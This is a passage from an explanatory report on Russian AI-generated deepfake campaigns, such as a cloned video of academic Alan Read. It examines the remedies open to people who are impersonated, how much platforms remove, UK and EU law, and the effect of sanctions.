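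VIGINUM continued to publicise them. On 21 August it told the news agency AFP about new operations against Attal, according to La Gazette France's *Présidentielle* (2026). There is a good case for doing this before an election, because voters who know about a campaign may be more sceptical of its next fake, and candidates can answer rumours before they spread. If a government kept quiet and a fake then spread widely, people could reasonably ask why it hadn't warned them. But an official announcement is news, so the agency can give a fake far more publicity than the people who made it can.

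ISD's position has become a little more flexible. In September 2026 it published a long study of a campaign that it said had little direct reach. The study met ISD's condition about patterns in a large dataset, and ISD presented the campaign as predictable and full of mistakes. It argued that exposing such weaknesses can be a show of strength, but acknowledged that publicity can also prove to the network's funders that the network still matters.

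How journalists report a fake probably matters as much as whether they report it. A headline that repeats an accusation still spreads it, even if the headline says it is false. An article helps the network much less if it explains how the fake was made, says how many people the video really reached and doesn't link to it.

The Read video was a doubtful subject for an article of its own by ISD's test, because there is no public evidence that many real people saw it and the network had been cloning academics for more than a year. But Mosolova's article was about a wider increase in AI videos, and it quoted only one line of the fake speech alongside Read's rejection of it. The article also helped Read, because anyone who comes across the video and searches for his name can now find a prominent report that he never said those things.

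## What platforms, the law and the person impersonated can do

Someone in Alan Read's position has a reasonable chance of getting a platform to remove copies of the fake video, but very little chance of finding or punishing whoever made it. The quickest ways to get copies removed are a report to the platform and a copyright complaint from the owner of the original footage. Defamation and data protection law are much more effective against a named person in Britain than against an anonymous account that may belong to a contractor in Moscow.

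### Reporting the post

Mosolova writes that before Read appeared in a deepfake himself, he sometimes reported the ones he came across and sometimes scrolled past them. Reporting a video is free, and he doesn't need to know who made it. Impersonation is a better ground for a report than disinformation, because a moderator can compare the clip with the King's reel but can't fact-check an opinion about Macron.

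Atanasova and colleagues counted more than 180 people and institutions whose identities the network had used since September 2024, and encouraged them to file complaints through the platforms' formal procedures. Before complaining, they should save the video, the address of the post and the name of the account, because researchers may lose evidence that connects the account to other fakes once the platform deletes the post.

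A report to a platform usually covers one post, but Matryoshka tends to post a fake on X from two or three accounts within a few minutes. Platforms can search for identical copies automatically, and ISD wants them to work together to find the same video on several sites. A forger can often defeat simple matching by cropping or re-editing the clip.

### King's copyright in the footage

King's probably has a legal claim that Read lacks. Copyright in a promotional video normally belongs to the organisation that produced it, so King's, or a company it hired, can object that someone copied the reel without permission. The copyright owner doesn't have to show that the speech was false or that anyone suffered harm.

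Large platforms take these complaints seriously because American law protects them from liability for users' infringements only if they remove the material promptly. The person who posted the video can contest the removal, but has to give a name and address and accept the authority of an American court, which a covert operator is unlikely to do honestly.

The claim covers the footage but not the cloned voice, since British law gives people no general right to control their own voice or likeness. If the forger had shown only a portrait of Macron while the cloned voice played, King's would have had a much weaker case. Read also depends on his employer to make the complaint, and Aaron, the ambulance worker, would have had to ask the North West Ambulance Service to make his.

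### Data protection, defamation and the police

A recognisable face and voice are personal data. British data protection law lets people ask whoever holds such data to correct or erase it, and the holder normally has a month to answer. That is slow for a fake that has most of its effect within a few days. Read could also write only to the platform, which could argue that it isn't responsible for what a user uploaded. He could then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, but that would take longer still.

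Defamation is the obvious claim for someone with a damaged reputation. Mortimer (2026) notes in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that even politicians would need to bring costly proceedings, often against anonymous accounts. In England, a claimant must show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. That would be difficult for Read, because the speech was fairly mild and there is no sign that many people saw it.

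A court can order a platform to disclose the details it holds about an account's owner. Matryoshka has often used bought or stolen accounts, so those details might lead only to a reseller or to someone whose password the network had stolen. A defamation claim must normally be brought within one year of first publication. The video was online by 27 February 2026, so Read has until late February 2027 at the latest.

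The police can't do much either. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he was joining a rival party, Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who told him it did not meet the legal test for a crime. If a fake video about an MP's own party doesn't meet that test, one that invents a professor's opinion of Macron probably doesn't either.

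The closest offence is false communications, in section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023. Solicitors Journal's *Online disinformation and the law* explains that the sender must know the information is false and intend to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. Whoever made the video certainly knew that Read hadn't said those words, but was probably trying to change viewers' opinions rather than harm them. Full Fact's *Our policy calls* points out that the offence also doesn't cover people who share a fake believing it is real.

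The most useful remedy may be a public denial. The University of Bristol issued one for Ronald Hutton, and King's could do the same for Read by publishing the original reel next to a short statement. A worried colleague or a journalist could then find both, although this wouldn't remove the fake.

### How much platforms remove

Platforms became much better at removing Matryoshka's posts during 2025. X removed 20% of the posts that ISD sampled in the first quarter and 73% in the second, when TikTok and Bluesky each removed more than 90%. Because the share of sampled posts that survived on X fell from 80% to 27%, the network would have had to triple its output there to keep the same number online.

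ISD offers two possible reasons. Platforms may have put more effort into investigating the network, or its use of bots may have become so blatant that automatic systems caught it. If the second is right, X may have been removing spam without anyone recognising it as part of a Russian operation, and the network could recover by using fewer bots.

The percentages cover only the posts that ISD found, and they don't show how long each post stayed up. A platform that deletes a fake after a week can have the same removal rate as one that deletes it within an hour. Removing a post also doesn't remove an email to a newsroom or a copy on Telegram, which ISD did not include.

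Atanasova and colleagues judged X less favourably, finding that it still hosted "clearly illegal content" while Bluesky had acted against most of the accounts involved. Their research ended in May 2025, halfway through the quarter in which ISD saw the improvement, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

TikTok told the BBC that it had removed more than 75 covert influence operations worldwide in 2025. That count is hard to compare with ISD's percentages, because an operation can consist of a handful of accounts or thousands, and nobody knows how many operations TikTok missed. Comparable removal rates for late 2026 don't appear to be public. Older figures may no longer hold after the hijacking of Bluesky accounts in April 2026, because a platform that easily spots new impostor accounts may find it harder to notice when someone else has taken over a real professor's account.

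### Community Notes on X

X relies heavily on Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections that appear under misleading posts. Other users rate each draft, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. To test for this, software estimates how much of a note's support comes from people who share a political outlook, discounts that part, and checks whether enough support remains.

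This makes it hard for one political side to use notes against the other, but it is poorly suited to Storm-1516, whose stories exploit arguments that already divide people. *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Big Take podcast, reported in May that fewer than 20% of nearly 200 Storm-1516 fakes on X carried a note. While Bloomberg was investigating, X removed only about 20 of the accounts that often spread the stories. It declined to comment.

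A missing note matters less on a typical Matryoshka post, because a fake that only bots have seen hasn't misled anyone, and there is nobody to write a correction. It matters more for Storm-1516. Even when a note is published, the video stays online, and copies on other platforms won't have the note.

### When British law requires removal

The Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful material on social media, doesn't make disinformation illegal in itself or treat AI-generated content differently. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Leicester asks about combatting AI deepfakes* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that British law should apply whether a person or AI produced the content, and that the Act does this. For an adult in Read's position, the question under the Act is usually whether posting the video was a crime.

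Foreign interference, an offence created by the National Security Act 2023, is the crime most likely to apply. The Online Safety Act lists it as a priority offence. Platforms must assess the risk that people will use their services to commit it, take proportionate steps to keep such material away from users, and remove the material swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

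Under the Act, a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of the offence is present and no such grounds to infer a successful defence. This is a lower standard than the one given by Mosolova, who writes that platforms must remove material they can "prove" to be foreign influence.

The first element is easy to infer in the Read case. The offence covers misrepresentation, including about who is speaking, and King's own reel shows that someone replaced Read's words.

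The platform must also be able to infer that the person responsible acted for a foreign power or meant to benefit one. NewsGuard's judgement that Matryoshka was probably behind the video might well be enough. A moderator who saw the clip before NewsGuard examined it would have had only an obscure account and a speech against Macron to go on, and many people who dislike Macron have no connection to Russia.

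The hardest element to establish is the intended effect, which has to concern Britain. The Act's examples include interfering with how people take part in British politics and harming the country's safety or interests. The Read video attacked the French president and the EU, which Britain has left. A lawyer could argue that anything designed to weaken European support for Ukraine harms British interests, but a platform would have a much stronger case against a fake about a British election.

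Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill* also mentions practical problems in enforcing the offence, and notes that it does not cover political deepfakes made domestically. A platform can avoid these difficulties by removing a video under its own rules on impersonation or fake accounts, since it then doesn't have to link the video to the Kremlin.

The Act gives no fixed deadline for removing foreign interference. The government has been more specific about intimate images shared without consent. Westminster Brief records that an amendment discussed in the Lords required their removal "as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours". A critic in that debate said responsible companies already moved quickly and the others would continue to ignore the law. The deadline wouldn't cover Read's video, and 48 hours is long compared with the time most fakes circulate.

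### The May 2026 elections

British officials expected deepfakes in the local and devolved elections of May 2026. They found some, but no sign that they had a large effect. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, piloted software to find them. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these "really quite misleading" and referred them to platforms or the police.

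Ten posts in three million is one in 300,000. The software may have missed others, and the published figures don't show how many. Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, had warned MPs to expect deepfakes, but he said the posts hadn't had a giant effect. He did not identify any of them as Russian.

A poll seems to contradict this. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reports that 30% of voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated material about a candidate or politician before the elections. The poll surveyed 2,005 adults (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*), so sampling error can't explain the difference. But it asked about a much broader category, which could include jokes and openly labelled videos. Also, a single popular clip can reach millions, and people often mistake real recordings for fakes.

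Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes some of what voters saw, including a fake image of a Reform UK MP and a fake video of people in the street saying how they would vote. An independent candidate in Glasgow posted AI videos of himself supposedly meeting voters, labelled as "illustrative". Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign was about misleading bar charts on paper leaflets.

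The Electoral Commission now wants to warn candidates within three hours of a deepfake appearing, roughly the time Rangarajan thinks one takes to go viral. He calls the approach "perpetrator neutral", because tracing the maker takes weeks or months. This is a sensible way round the problem of attribution, but it would not have helped Read, because the Commission designed the pilot to find material that misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted candidates.

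The Commission also can't force a platform to act. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reported in January that the Commission was seeking legally enforceable takedown powers. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that politicians were in a "weird grey area" because the Commission had little authority online and the Online Safety Act didn't cover elections. She slightly overstated this, since the Act covers foreign interference in elections, but a fake by a British prankster could easily fall outside it.

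### What has changed since May

By early December 2026 Parliament had not created a general offence of making political deepfakes. The bill most likely to create one was the Representation of the People Bill, which the Lords were still debating. Mortimer reports that ministers rejected calls to use the bill to ban deepfakes of politicians, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real.

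This is a good argument against making platforms scan everything, because detectors often fail on unfamiliar clips. It is less convincing when the person in the video complains. Freeman knew he hadn't changed parties, and nobody needed a detector to find out what Read had said in the King's reel.

A narrower change would update the offence of making false statements about a candidate's character or conduct. That law dates from 1983, and Full Fact notes that it doesn't mention cloned voices or synthetic video. The Electoral Commission and a parliamentary inquiry led by the Speaker have asked for an update. Read was not a candidate, so the change would not have protected him.

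A few days after ministers rejected the ban, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, told an audience in Doha to expect more "cognitive warfare". The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports her claim that Russia was dramatically increasing its misinformation budget and using AI to personalise manipulation on a large scale. Her example was a "completely fake" story from that week about a call between the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Macron. She gave no budget figures, and Russia denies conducting hybrid warfare. A fake about the prime minister is obviously connected to British interests, unlike the Read video, so a platform would find the foreign interference offence easier to apply.

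### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires every platform to let people report illegal material and to explain its decisions, but it doesn't ban disinformation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and TikTok, must also assess whether their services endanger elections, public debate or fundamental rights, and reduce the risks they find. The law lists prominent labels on realistic fakes of real people as one way to do this. These extra duties have applied to the first of the large platforms since August 2023. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

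Under the DSA, the Commission therefore judges whether X's overall system for dealing with fakes is adequate. A single video like Read's can be evidence of a failure, but the Commission doesn't order platforms to delete individual posts. Bluesky is too small for the additional duties that apply to X, yet it removed a larger share of Matryoshka's posts than X did.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for misleading blue ticks, a poor public archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The ticks matter for impersonation because users once took them as proof of identity, and X now sells them. How X handles disinformation is still unsettled. The Commission has been examining since 2023 whether Community Notes work well enough, and Big Take described the investigation of X as ongoing in May 2026.

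The labelling rules in the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the requirement is lighter for obviously satirical or artistic work. Companies that provide generators must ensure that software can detect that their output is artificial, but those with generators already on the market were given a few extra months to comply.

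These rules cover a video made in Russia and shown to people in France, but an operation that hides its identity won't label its own fakes. The duty on generators to mark their output is more promising because it doesn't depend on the forger's honesty, though someone who runs a downloaded voice model can switch the marking off. None of these labelling duties applied when the BBC reported on Read in February.

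### The "Polexit" videos

Videos of AI-generated women calling for "Polexit", Poland's departure from the EU, went viral on TikTok in late December 2025. The women didn't exist, so there was no impersonated person to complain, and no university owned the footage. Poland's government instead asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok.

Adam Szłapka, the government's spokesman, told reporters there was "no doubt" that the videos were Russian disinformation, because their Polish contained Russian syntax. The syntax is a reasonable clue, like the Russian-style party abbreviation in Matryoshka's posts about Germany, but it doesn't justify so much certainty.

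TikTok removed the clips and the accounts that had posted them. The Commission does not appear to have announced a formal investigation in response to Poland's request. It may have made further enquiries privately or added the videos to the case it had opened against TikTok a year earlier over the risks to Romania's presidential election.

The Commission might have had good reasons not to open a new case. With the accounts gone, it would have needed to show a wider weakness in TikTok's system, and one set of videos is thin evidence of that. In the Romanian case, by contrast, the country's highest court had just annulled an election. The Polish case suggests that political pressure can speed up the removal of a conspicuous fake, but TikTok might have removed these videos anyway once journalists began writing about them.

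### Whether sanctions reduced the activity

Sanctions freeze the assets of the people and organisations named and bar Western companies from dealing with them. Governments have repeatedly sanctioned the Social Design Agency (SDA) and people tied to Storm-1516. Activity continued after each round of sanctions, and often grew.

| Sanctions | What happened next |
|---|---|
| EU on the SDA, July 2023 | Matryoshka appeared on X two months later; Doppelgänger continued |
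| United States on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, December 2024 | Storm-1516's false claims about France or Germany rose from 12 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, while those about the United States fell from 11 to one |
| EU on John Mark Dougan, December 2025 | Storm-1516's output in the first quarter of 2026 was double that of a year earlier, according to Big Take |
| Britain on 49 SDA workers, May 2026 | A new Doppelgänger wave began on 7 October |

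The presidential election had ended before the American sanctions took effect, so the sanctions may not explain the fall in claims about the United States. The total number of claims across the three countries rose from 23 to 31.

Sanctions have so far failed to stop these operations, but the table doesn't prove that they achieved nothing. Output might have grown even faster without them, particularly as AI made production cheaper and new elections approached. Matryoshka's place in the table also depends on the unconfirmed theory that the SDA runs it.

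The likely reason is that the people responsible live in Russia and their main customer is the Russian state. A video editor in Moscow who can no longer holiday in Italy will still receive a salary. The Financial Express reported that Britain also sanctioned several Russian media organisations in December 2025 for alleged information warfare. Sanctions work better against named organisations than against disposable accounts.

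Sanctions may be more useful against the people and outlets these operations pay abroad. Storm-1516 has needed foreign news sites and influencers, who have bank accounts and reputations to lose. An influencer might refuse a payment that could lead to prosecution, but the operation pays through intermediaries, so the influencer may not know where the money came from.

### The free speech objection

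Stricter removal duties could lead platforms to delete lawful speech. A company that faces a large fine for leaving a fake online but none for deleting a genuine video has an incentive to delete whenever it is unsure. Satire is especially at risk because a good impression of a politician can sound like a voice clone. Governments might also label embarrassing material as foreign disinformation.

The fact-checking organisation Full Fact also expressed concern about free speech and the burden of proof when the government proposed the false communications offence. In January 2026, shortly after the Polexit videos, Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a bill to put the DSA into effect because he thought it would give officials too much control over what people could say online.

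There is also evidence that a ban on all false AI material would catch much that is fairly harmless. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged that 66 of them (59%) had little or no potential to cause specific harms. The other 46 (41%) had more, which is a reason not to leave all such material alone. The study didn't use a representative sample, so the true shares could be quite different.

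A rule can target impersonation without restricting opinions. Anyone may say that Macron is aboard the Titanic, and if a platform removes the Read video, its maker can still give the same speech in their own voice. The removal doesn't suppress Read's opinions, because he never expressed the ones in the video. The rule could exempt obvious parody, require platforms to decide quickly after a complaint from the person shown, and let whoever posted the video appeal.

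People could still abuse such a rule. A politician caught on a real recording could call it a clone and demand its removal, so a complaint alone shouldn't be enough. The platform would need to see the original footage or other evidence, which is easy to provide for a promotional reel but often impossible for a private conversation. The person impersonated would also have to know the fake existed, and Read might never have found out if an account hadn't tagged him.
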